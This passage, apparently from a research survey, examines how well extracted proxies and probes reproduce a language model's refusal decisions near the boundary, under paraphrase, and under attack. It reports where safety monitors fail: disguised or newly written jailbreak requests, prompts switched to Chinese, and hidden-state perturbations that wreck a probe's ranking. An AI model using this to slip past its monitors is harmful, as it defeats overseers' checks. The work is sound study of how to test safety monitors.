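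Finding cases near a language model's decision boundary is also difficult because two prompts have no obvious midpoint. A researcher could average their hidden states, but there may be no real prompt that produces the average. The researcher therefore needs to find actual prompts that fall near the boundary.

### What "near the boundary" means for a prompt

A prompt can be a close case in at least three ways, and each needs its own test.

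| Kind of close case | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| The decision varies between samples | The model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" in four of ten runs |
| A paraphrase changes the decision | The model refuses to explain how to "kill" the process but explains how to "stop" it |
| A small change of intent should change the decision | One user wants to stop a process on her own computer, another on a computer he has broken into |

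A researcher's own judgment is a poor guide to where a model's decision boundary lies. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) compiled 300 requests in five grades, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The models refused only 0.3% of requests in the middle grade, "borderline", and 57% of those in the next grade, "likely harmful", so their boundary was closer to "likely harmful".

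Test sets also stop being difficult as models change. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports how six commercial models responded to 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal test set, so a proxy that always predicted compliance would match any of these models on at least 97% of those prompts. The models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set.

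Prompts near the target's decision boundary need to be identified from the target's behavior rather than the proxy's score. Prompts that score close to one half are near the proxy's boundary, but the target's decisions may be consistent on all of them. Selecting by score would also miss prompts that the proxy scores near zero or one but on which the target's decisions are inconsistent.

### When the decision varies between samples

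To find unstable prompts, a researcher gives the target each prompt many times and keeps those that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Jordan did this on a small scale, collecting four more responses whenever a model refused a prompt from outside the harmful category. He counted the decision as mixed if two judges agreed that at least one response was a refusal and at least one was not. The number of mixed prompts ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across models, 1.6% to 13.6% of the repeated prompts were mixed.

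These counts are probably too low. Jordan did not repeat the prompts that a model had answered the first time, and four responses often miss a rare outcome. If a model answers a prompt 10% of the time, all four responses will be refusals about two-thirds of the time.

Selecting prompts on so few responses also makes them look more balanced than they are. The models answered the mixed prompts 42.3% of the time in the responses Jordan used for selection, but 23.1% of the time in new responses to the same prompts. A stricter labeling rule may explain part of the drop. Researchers should therefore use one batch of responses to choose the prompts and a new batch to score the proxy.

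Raw agreement is nearly useless on these prompts, because the noise ceiling is at most 60% if the target refuses each one between 40% and 60% of the time. The better test is whether the proxy's probabilities follow the target's refusal rates. For example, the proxy should give lower scores to prompts the target refuses 30% of the time than to prompts it refuses 70% of the time. Researchers can measure this with squared probability disagreement and with skill relative to a forecast that gives every unstable prompt the same probability.

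Gondil tested an unusual proxy, the target model's own forecast. He asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then gave each model the same request in a new conversation. Each of the 300 requests came in three wordings. The table shows how often the forecasts were right, grouped by how often the model refused the request.

| Refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
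|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Accuracy dropped sharply in the two middle groups, partly because of how Gondil formed the groups. For a request in these groups, the model usually made the same decision on two of the wordings and the opposite decision on the third. A forecaster who ignored the wording and always predicted each request's more common decision would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was about that accurate, and the two Claude models were somewhat more accurate.

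Confidence ratings were only sometimes useful for spotting wrong forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85.4% of its forecasts, and 98.3% of those were right. But GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong forecasts.

Gondil also reports that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. He concludes that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and complying, and that the transition between the two is fairly sharp. His design can't support this conclusion. With one response to each of three wordings, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so no request can fall between 40% and 60% unless it has more or fewer responses than planned. A request that the model refuses half the time would have a measured rate of 33% or 67% in three cases out of four, and 0% or 100% in the rest.

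The number of requests in the two middle groups is a better indication. GPT-5.2 had 75, a quarter of the total, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models and 18 for Llama. Some of these requests may have been unstable and others sensitive to wording, and the design can't separate the two. Larsen collected 20 responses per prompt and found that for 7.9% of harmful prompts, no label covered more than 60% of the responses. That figure is for one small model, with three possible labels and responses from four temperatures.

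The model seems to consistently refuse or consistently answer most prompts, but estimating how many it refuses about half the time requires sampling many responses to the same wording at one temperature. Even with 20 responses, a prompt that the model refuses exactly half the time has only a 74% chance of an observed refusal rate from 40% to 60%.

Some studies remove unstable prompts on purpose. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes collecting 25 responses to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then discarding every prompt for which fewer than 80% of the responses were clear refusals or clear compliance. This is reasonable for studying how refusals look inside a model, because it gives two clean groups to compare. But if researchers trained and tested a proxy on such data, its fidelity there would be no evidence of its fidelity on unstable prompts.

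### When a paraphrase changes the decision

Models that refuse most harmful requests can still be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on harmful requests with small edits that preserved their meaning. Both models refused more than 94% of the edited prompts, but about a third of the original requests had at least one edited version that a model did not refuse. Part of this gap arises because each additional version is another chance for a model not to refuse. For some written material, such as ransom notes, more than 20% of the edits changed the decision, while none did for executable malware.

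Changing a single word can change whether a model refuses a prompt. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced one suspicious-sounding word with a harmless synonym in each of a set of harmless prompts that models had refused. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a neutral word instead, as a control, changed the rate by at most two points.

For *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built the largest collection of paraphrases for this purpose. They took 2,000 prompts from three public test sets and had each rewritten five ways, for example in a different register or with a softer keyword. They kept rewrites that were similar in meaning, were not nearly identical in spelling, and received a middling risk score from automatic safety filters. This left about 10,000 prompts.

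Their main measure compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It combines differences in the words' numerical representations, in the model's next-token probabilities and in perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to the model) into one score. A refusal counts as severely inconsistent if this score is at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

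The measure may not capture contradictory decisions. The five accepted prompts can come from anywhere in the collection, so they need not be rewrites of the refused one, and the score doesn't count pairs of paraphrases that got opposite decisions. Perplexity has half the weight in the score, so differences in style may explain some of the result. Anonto and colleagues also labeled refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which misses indirect refusals. Since they tried to include only harmless prompts, the results don't show how rewording affects harmful ones.

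The paraphrases themselves would still make a good test for a proxy. For each pair of paraphrases $x$ and $x'$, the researcher would compare the decisions of the target $T$ with the predictions of the proxy $P$ and calculate two rates:

$$\text{flips reproduced} = \Pr\left[P(x)=T(x),\ P(x')=T(x') \mid T(x)\neq T(x')\right]$$

$$\text{false flips} = \Pr\left[P(x)\neq P(x') \mid T(x)=T(x')\right]$$

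Suppose the target gives opposite decisions on 50 of 1,000 pairs of prompts. A proxy that ignores wording gives both prompts in a pair the same label, so it is wrong about one prompt in each of those 50 pairs. If it is right about everything else, it matches the target on 1,950 of 2,000 prompts, a raw agreement of 97.5%, but reproduces none of the 50 flips.

False flips need checking because small classifiers are sensitive to wording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that rates whether a conversation is safe, on differently worded refusals. Refusals in pirate language had an average safety score of 0.96, close to the 0.999 for standard refusals. For at least one prompt, though, switching to the pirate version changed the score by 0.98, almost the whole scale. Although Llama Guard is not an extracted proxy, a proxy could have the same weakness, and an average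 would hide it.

The target's randomness can cause flips unrelated to wording. If the target refuses both versions of a prompt 90% of the time, one response to each will differ in 18% of cases. Taking the majority decision over several responses to each version reduces this problem. Researchers can also give the target the same prompt twice and check that rewording changes the decision more often than repetition does.

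### When a change of intent should change the decision

The remaining test uses pairs of prompts on the same topic, where the model should refuse one and answer the other. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built 1,539 such pairs about politics for *Safety for Whom?*. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of that policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Whether a model should refuse the harmful prompt is a policy choice, and the researchers were training a model for settings where political persuasion is not allowed.

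One version of Qwen3-8B was trained mainly on examples of refusing political persuasion, and another was trained on the same examples plus 4,986 harmless prompts from similar pairs.

| Training data | Refused, harmful side | Refused, harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Without harmless paired prompts | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| With harmless paired prompts | 87.7% | 4.2% |

The improvement on the harmless side is far larger than the differences of up to 6.5 points from retraining with another random seed. The 4.2-point drop on the harmful side is only slightly larger than the seed differences there (up to 3.1 points), so it may be partly noise. López-Ávila and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and all the pairs are about one topic.

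They also scored the harmful and harmless prompts separately, so the share of pairs on which a model got both decisions right is unknown, but the separate rates put bounds on it. If a model is right on a share $h$ of the harmful prompts and a share $b$ of the harmless ones, it is right on both prompts in at least $h + b - 1$ of the pairs, and in no more than the smaller of $h$ and $b$. That share is between 58.9% and 67.1% for the first version and between 83.6% and 87.7% for the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the second version was better at separating the pairs, however the errors were distributed.

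The two versions must have made different decisions on at least 28.8% of the harmless prompts, so a perfect copy of one would match the other on at most 71.2% of them. A modest change to the target's training data can therefore make an existing proxy inaccurate near the decision boundary.

In a different test of intent, Jordan took 265 cases in which a model had given mixed decisions on a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model then answered every time in 263 of the cases, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference. A proxy that mainly detects topics would still predict refusals for many of the rewritten prompts.

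*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These probes were trained on harm labels, so the result may not apply to proxies trained on a model's refusals.

The more closely harmful and harmless prompts match, the more alternative explanations for a probe's accuracy they rule out. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports testing probes on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Length can't explain this result, but requests of equal length can still differ in topic and vocabulary. The researchers therefore also used XSTest, which matches safe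 and unsafe prompts more closely.

Two figures measure how well a proxy matches the target on the pairs. The first is the share of pairs that the proxy separates correctly, out of those that the target separates correctly. A proxy that only detects topics would score badly on it, but a good harm detector would score well. The second is the share of pairs on which the proxy matches both of the target's decisions, out of those where the target made at least one mistake. This is the paired version of the share of errors reproduced.

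Researchers can also vary the size of the change. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives instructions for a language model to rewrite a text at three levels. The first keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. A researcher could rewrite each refused prompt this way and record the level at which the target starts to comply and the level at which the proxy first predicts compliance. People would need to check the rewrites, because dropping one detail can remove everything harmful from one request and nothing important from another.

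## Agreement under attack and on unfamiliar inputs

A fidelity score is an average over prompts, so it depends on how often each kind of prompt appears in the test set. Those frequencies don't apply under attack, because the attacker chooses the prompts. An attacker who finds a prompt on which the proxy and its target disagree can send it every time, even if only one in a million prompts from ordinary users would produce a disagreement.

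Unfamiliar inputs cause a milder version of the same problem, because nobody picks them to cause errors. But traffic in a new language or with longer documents can contain many prompts of a kind that was rare or absent in the test set.

### What a score on ordinary prompts guarantees

Let $u(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in the ordinary traffic on which researchers measured fidelity, and $v(x)$ its share in some new traffic. Let $\rho$ be the largest value of $v(x)/u(x)$ for any prompt. The disagreement rate on the new traffic, $\delta_v$, is the total share of the prompts on which the proxy $P$ and the target $T$ differ:

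$$\delta_v = \sum_{P(x)\neq T(x)} v(x) = \sum_{P(x)\neq T(x)} \frac{v(x)}{u(x)}\,u(x) \;\le\; \rho \sum_{P(x)\neq T(x)} u(x) = \rho\,\delta_u$$

Suppose the proxy and the model disagree on 1% of ordinary prompts ($\delta_u = 0.01$). If no prompt is more than 5 times as common in the new traffic ($\rho = 5$), they disagree on at most 5% of it. Once $\rho$ reaches $1/\delta_u$, or 100 in this case, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A prompt that never occurs in ordinary traffic makes $\rho$ infinite, so even perfect agreement on ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee agreement on that prompt.

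The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts are in Chinese, and the proxy disagrees with the model on all of those prompts and no others. If Chinese prompts rise to 5% of traffic, disagreement also rises to 5%, the most the bound allows. If an attacker writes only in Chinese, disagreement rises to 100%.

More accurate proxies don't help much. Guaranteeing 90% agreement when $\rho$ is 1,000 would require a disagreement rate of at most 0.01% on ordinary prompts. To be 95% confident of that, a researcher would need to test about 30,000 prompts without finding any disagreement, and the randomness in the target's responses would usually produce some by itself.

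*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) defines a good copy as one that an attacker can't reliably tell from the original. The attacker sends prompts to one of the two models and guesses which one is answering. The copy passes if no attacker in a stated class, with a stated number of queries and amount of computing, can do better than random guessing by more than a stated margin, called the advantage. The claim applies only to a stated distribution of prompts.

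A short calculation shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Consider an attacker who knows how both the proxy and the target classify every prompt. If $q$ random prompts include one on which they disagree, the attacker identifies the proxy with certainty, and otherwise has to guess. The advantage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-\delta_u)^q\right]$$

If the proxy and the model disagree on 1% of prompts, an attacker's advantage over chance in telling them apart is 0.005 with one random prompt and 0.32 with a hundred. An attacker who can choose a prompt on which they disagree needs only that prompt to reach the maximum advantage of 0.5.

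Hasan's own experiments used a fixed set of prompts. He trained a small Qwen model on 4,000 responses from a larger one, which raised the average similarity between the two models' responses from 0.788 to 0.862. A judge that saw one response from each still identified the larger model's response 58.1% of the time, down from 65.8% before training. The judge could have relied on style and formatting, so this result doesn't show that the two models refused different requests.

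### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

The clearest early measurement of how agreement falls on chosen inputs comes from image classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues used a target network to label a training set from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, then repeatedly trained copies on those labels. Some copies shared the target's random starting weights, its random ordering of the training examples, or both.

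The researchers measured agreement on ordinary test images, on test images altered slightly to fool the target, and on images made of random pixels.

| Randomness shared with the target | Test images | Altered images | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and training order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Training order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
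| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Copies that shared no randomness disagreed on 32.9% of the altered images, compared with 6.6% of the test images. Even copies that shared both sources of randomness disagreed on about a quarter of the altered images, because small differences in GPU arithmetic during training were enough to change the resulting model.

It is unclear which models the percentages compare. Jagielski and colleagues describe measuring agreement among the ten copies in each group, but their caption describes the figures as agreement with the target. The drop is informative either way, because agreement among copies limits their average fidelity to the target. When two copies disagree, at most one of them can match the target, so if the copies agree on a share $a$ of images, their average fidelity is at most $(1+a)/2$. This limit is about 84% for the altered images in the last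 row, compared with 97% for the test images.

The 93% agreement on test images is higher than accuracy alone would produce. The networks were about 90% accurate, and two such networks with independent errors would agree on about 81% of images. The images on which nearly all of the 90 copies agreed with the target tended to be the most typical of their category.

Unlike these copies, a safety proxy chooses between two labels instead of ten and is usually far simpler than its target. These differences could raise or lower its agreement under attack. Recovering a network's weights directly, instead of training a copy, can avoid the problem, but *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on a network with 16,721 parameters, while language models have billions.

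### Unfamiliar and disguised prompts

Probes on language models have shown even larger drops in recent tests. Most of these tests use harm labels, so they measure task accuracy and give only indirect evidence about fidelity.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts in two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, and probes for larger models did no better overall. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar sources, so wording alone was enough to classify most of those prompts.

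The tests used one fixed threshold for each probe. Some probes might have done better with a new threshold, if they still scored harmful prompts above harmless ones. But whoever deploys a monitor has to choose its threshold before seeing the inputs it will classify.

Randomly splitting a collection into training and test prompts can't reveal this weakness, because each source appears in both sets. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) describes a stricter test that trains a probe on six safety benchmarks, tests it on a seventh, and repeats this until each benchmark has been held out once. The same design would work for an extracted proxy, with the target's decisions as labels. The lowest of the seven scores would be a better guide than the average to how the proxy might handle an unfamiliar source.

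A detector can completely stop matching its model's safety decisions when the language of the prompts changes. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a detector that looks for English words associated with refusal in a model's predictions. On 315 harmful prompts in Chinese, the detector stopped working, although the model still recognized the requests as harmful and refused in Chinese. Rebuilding the word list from Chinese prompts largely fixed the detector.

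*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, reports the widest set of comparisons, testing probes for harmful cybersecurity requests on several kinds of prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts missed by a linear probe that averages over tokens and by the more elaborate probe that the team selected for further work.

| Harmful prompts | Linear probe | Selected probe |
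|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Requests buried in very long text | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Requests in known disguises | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Requests in newly written disguises | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The better design nearly solved long text and known disguises, neither of which was in the training data, but it barely helped with the new disguises. A good score on a public collection of attacks therefore doesn't rule out a high error rate on the next attack. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports a probe with an F1 of 99% on one public test set and 83% to 84% on two others, but leaves robustness against attackers to future work.

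These miss rates don't measure fidelity. The Gemini researchers checked that each newly written disguise still drew a harmful response, so a proxy that perfectly copied the responding model's decisions would miss every one of those prompts.

### Probes that read only the last token

Many probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to respond. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested whether these probes miss information present at earlier tokens. He trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three open models, then tested them on harmful requests that were not in the training data, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak text. Both tests used the same requests, so any drop in performance came from the jailbreak text.

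He tested a second method, which follows the hidden states through the user's whole text. It fits one statistical model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then compares how well the two models fit a new sequence.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Last-token probe** | | | |
| Plain harmful requests detected | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
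| Disguised requests detected | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| **Sequence method** | | | |
| Disguised requests detected | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed 696 disguised requests in total. Doda could locate the original request within the longer prompt in 279 of these cases. When he applied the same probe to the request's own tokens, it flagged all 279. He concludes that the information was present earlier but that the probe could no longer detect it at the last token. A probe with sixteen times as many internal units did slightly better on two of the models and worse on the third, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the misses.

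The result for the 279 requests is weaker than it looks, because taking the highest score at any token flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak prompt. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore poor evidence of a harmful request. On Llama, the harmless prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998, while their last-token scores averaged 0.229.

The sequence method gives better evidence, because it recovered 652 of the 696 misses and raised fewer false alarms. But part of its success could come from the length of the jailbreak prompts, and Doda leaves tests that control for length to future work.

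Doda's probes also predict harm rather than refusal. A fidelity test would record the target's response to each disguised prompt, then check whether the last token or the full sequence predicts that response better.

### Why more sampling cannot settle the matter

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of average disagreement, but it can't rule out a small region where the proxy and the target always disagree. Jagielski and colleagues' twelve-unit network, mentioned earlier, contains such a region. Three units are enough to produce a bump, an output that is zero unless one input feature falls within a narrow range. Suppose there is one bump for each of $k$ features, and each bump is scaled to a maximum of 1. A final unit can add the bumps, subtract $k-1$ and replace any negative result with zero. Its output is then above zero only if all $k$ features are in their ranges.

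If each feature can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ separate places where this region could be. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so finding the region can take about $p^k$ queries.

Even with both networks' weights, checking whether they agree on every input is hard in general. Jagielski and colleagues prove the NP-hardness result mentioned earlier with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. They construct one network that always returns zero and another that returns something else only when the input selects numbers that add up to that total. The two networks are equivalent exactly when no such selection exists. A fast method for checking any two networks would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

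These worst-case results concern networks built for the purpose. Some comparisons are easy. Two linear probes that read the same hidden state and use a threshold of one half always agree if one's weights and constant are a positive multiple of the other's. But a linear proxy and the many layers of a language model have no such simple relationship, and a test that finds no disagreement doesn't show that the hard cases are absent.

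### How close disagreement can be

A geometric argument suggests that regions where the proxy and the model disagree can be close to ordinary hidden states even when random changes rarely reach them. Take a hidden state with 4,096 numbers and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each one. The noise vector is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{4096} = 64\sigma$ long. With the rest of the computation fixed, the proxy and the model's later layers each turn the noisy state into a decision. Suppose these decisions differ for 1% of the noisy states.

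The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses to study errors, limits how far the other noisy states can be from that region. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a region $A$ has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the set of points within $\eta$ standard deviations of it, $A_\eta$, satisfies

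$$\Pr[A_\eta] \ge \Phi(a+\eta)$$

A probability of 1% corresponds to $a=-2.33$. Setting $\eta=2.33$ gives $\Phi(0)=1/2$, so at least half of the noisy states lie within $2.33\sigma$ of a disagreement. A well-chosen change can therefore reach a disagreement even if it is about 27 times shorter than the random noise. At least 99% of the noisy states lie within $4.65\sigma$ of a disagreement.

Lowering the disagreement rate under noise moves the region of disagreement away only slowly. If the rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the bound on the median distance to the region would grow from $2.33\sigma$ to $4.75\sigma$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) applied the same inequality to the errors of five image classifiers. The nearest errors it found were already about as far away as the inequality allows, given the classifiers'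 error rates in noise.

The inequality measures distance from the noisy states, but the original state is guaranteed to be equally close to the region only in special cases, such as when the region has a flat boundary. The inequality also doesn't show that any prompt would produce the nearby hidden state, or that an attacker could find such a prompt.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked a score calculated by subtracting a refusal probe's output from a harm probe's output. They made small, deliberately chosen changes directly to the hidden states in ten combinations of model and random seed from four model families. The score's AUROC fell to between 0.000 and 0.002, so it ranked almost every pair of prompts in the wrong order. The changes also substantially weakened all six other harm probes tested at the same location.

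Li and colleagues changed only the inputs to the probes and kept the model's recorded responses. In a running model, the same changes might alter the response too, so the experiment shows that the score is fragile, but not how often it would stop matching the model's decision. To measure that, a researcher would pass each altered state through the model's remaining layers and compare the resulting decision with the proxy's.

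In a separate study, they trained a new probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's response would be safe. Its AUROC on Llama was 0.983 overall and 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so it did more than detect harmful requests. This is much closer to measuring fidelity, but the attack results are for the older score and don't show how well the new probe would hold up under attack.

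### Shared failures as evidence of fidelity

If an attack that fools the proxy also fools the target, the two may share a weakness. Jagielski and colleagues found that every altered image that fooled their most exact copies also fooled the original networks. An accurate copy should fail on the same inputs as its target, but shared failures don't prove that one classifier is a copy of the other.

Attacks often transfer between separately trained models. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), inputs designed to fool three simple classifiers also fooled every language model tested, with an average success rate of about 50% for two of the three. The transfer rate from an extracted proxy therefore needs to be compared with the rate from a control proxy attacked in the same way and with the same effort.

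*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) uses such a control in particle physics, comparing small networks that learned from a larger teacher with the same networks trained without one. In all 30 pairings of student and teacher, the student shared more of the teacher's mistakes than the same network trained without a teacher did. Because both networks had the same design and task, the extra shared mistakes are evidence of copying.

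For a safety proxy, a researcher would start with requests that both the proxy and the target refuse, then alter them. Let $F_T$ be the altered prompts on which the target switches to compliance, and $F_P$ those on which the proxy does. Two rates describe the overlap:

$$\text{failures reproduced} = \frac{|F_T \cap F_P|}{|F_T|} \qquad \text{failures carried over} = \frac{|F_T \cap F_P|}{|F_P|}$$

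The first is the share of the target's failures that the proxy predicts, and the second is the share of the proxy's failures that are also failures of the target. In the hypothetical results below, the target's decision changes for 100 of 1,000 altered prompts.

| Proxy | Proxy switches | Both switch | Failures reproduced | Failures carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted proxy | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
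| Control proxy | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Very fragile proxy | 900 | 100 | 100% | 11% |
| Very stable proxy | 10 | 10 | 10% | 100% |

The extracted proxy shares 30 percentage points more of the target's failures than the control does. The other two proxies show why failures need to be compared in both directions. The fragile proxy predicts every failure of the target only because almost anything makes it fail, and its failures transfer to the target about as often as random guesses would. Every failure of the stable proxy is also a failure of the target, but it misses 90% of the target's failures, so a team using it to estimate robustness would think the target much safer than it is.

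Researchers need a separate search to measure how failures transfer in each direction between the proxy and the target. If they keep only prompts that fool the proxy, they can measure only how many of those prompts also fool the target. To measure how many of the target's failures the proxy reproduces, they have to search against the target without using the proxy to choose prompts.

As with paraphrases, the target's randomness can cause apparent failures, so researchers should resample the original prompt as often as the altered one. They should also exclude alterations that remove the harmful part of a request, because counting them as shared failures would make a good harm detector look like a faithful copy of the target's safety decision.

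## Whether the proxy reads what the model's decision depends on

A proxy can predict a model's refusals without reading what causes them. Suppose a model's hidden state includes two numbers, each 0 or 1. One records whether the prompt mentions a weapon, and the other records whether the user wants to hurt someone. The model refuses whenever the user wants to hurt someone, and the weapon number has no effect. A probe trained on these refusals has learned to read only the weapon number.

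| Prompt | Weapon | Intent to hurt | Target model | Probe | Similar prompts in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I shoot my neighbor and get away with it? | 1 | 1 | refuses | refuse | 490 |
| How do police defuse a pipe bomb? | 1 | 0 | complies | refuse | 10 |
| How do I cut the brakes on my boss's car? | 0 | 1 | refuses | comply | 10 |
| How do I make lentil soup? | 0 | 0 | complies | comply | 490 |

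The probe matches the model on 98% of these prompts, with a kappa of 0.96. This supports the claim that the probe predicts the model's decision, but not the stronger claim that it reads the quantity that produces the decision. Equal agreement in the census experiment described earlier likewise didn't guarantee the same reasons. The probe scores high because weapons and bad intent usually occur together in the test set, so fidelity will drop sharply if users start asking about brakes instead of guns.

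In a similar case, real probes for harmful requests relied heavily on phrasing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the rewrites to avoid the pattern of the harmful prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased versions. To run this test on a refusal proxy, a researcher would also have to record whether the target answers the rewrites.

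### Control tasks

Some probes are flexible enough to fit meaningless labels. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can fit any labels on up to 4,097 prompts, barring coincidences such as duplicates. A perfect score on training prompts is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain the model's decision.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this flexibility. They studied probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. The score is

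$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table shows their results on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo's hidden states contain. Low selectivity shows only that the probe might have done nearly as well without the information, which may still be present.

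High selectivity doesn't show that a model uses a property either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, and a model can encode a property without using it, as the hypothetical model does with weapons.

A refusal proxy needs a different control task, one that assigns random labels by something that recurs across prompts, such as topic. For example, all chemistry prompts might be labeled as refusals and all banking prompts as compliance. If each prompt had its own random label instead, every probe would score about 50% on the test prompts, because they are new. If a probe learns the topic labels almost as well as it learns the real refusals, it may be classifying prompts by topic.

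*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for rewarding pure memorization, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions them. Its probing method scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the hidden states may make those labels easy to learn.

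Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted the idea to a simpler kind of probe, a direction in the space of hidden states found by subtracting the average state for one set of prompts from the average for another. The control direction comes from the same prompts with their labels randomly reassigned. Noël tested 11 combinations of model and concept, with either refusal or awareness of being tested as the concept. Only three of the real directions beat their controls by at least two standard deviations. The controls scored well partly because the method takes the best result from any layer and ignores the direction's sign.

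For refusal, this comparison could show only a small difference because the real directions already had an AUROC close to the maximum of 1. The test prompts were ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.993 on them.

### Changing what the probe reads

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that probes alone can't guarantee that the information they find affects the model's behavior. To test whether it does, a researcher has to intervene by changing a hidden state partway through the computation and letting the later layers finish.

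A linear probe depends on the hidden state $h$ only through the weighted sum $q = w \cdot h$. The researcher changes $q$ just enough to flip the probe's prediction, leaves the rest of the state as it was, and checks whether the model's decision flips too. Let $h'$ be the changed state, $P(h')$ the probe's new prediction and $T(h')$ the decision the model reaches from $h'$. For prompts on which the two agreed beforehand, the score is

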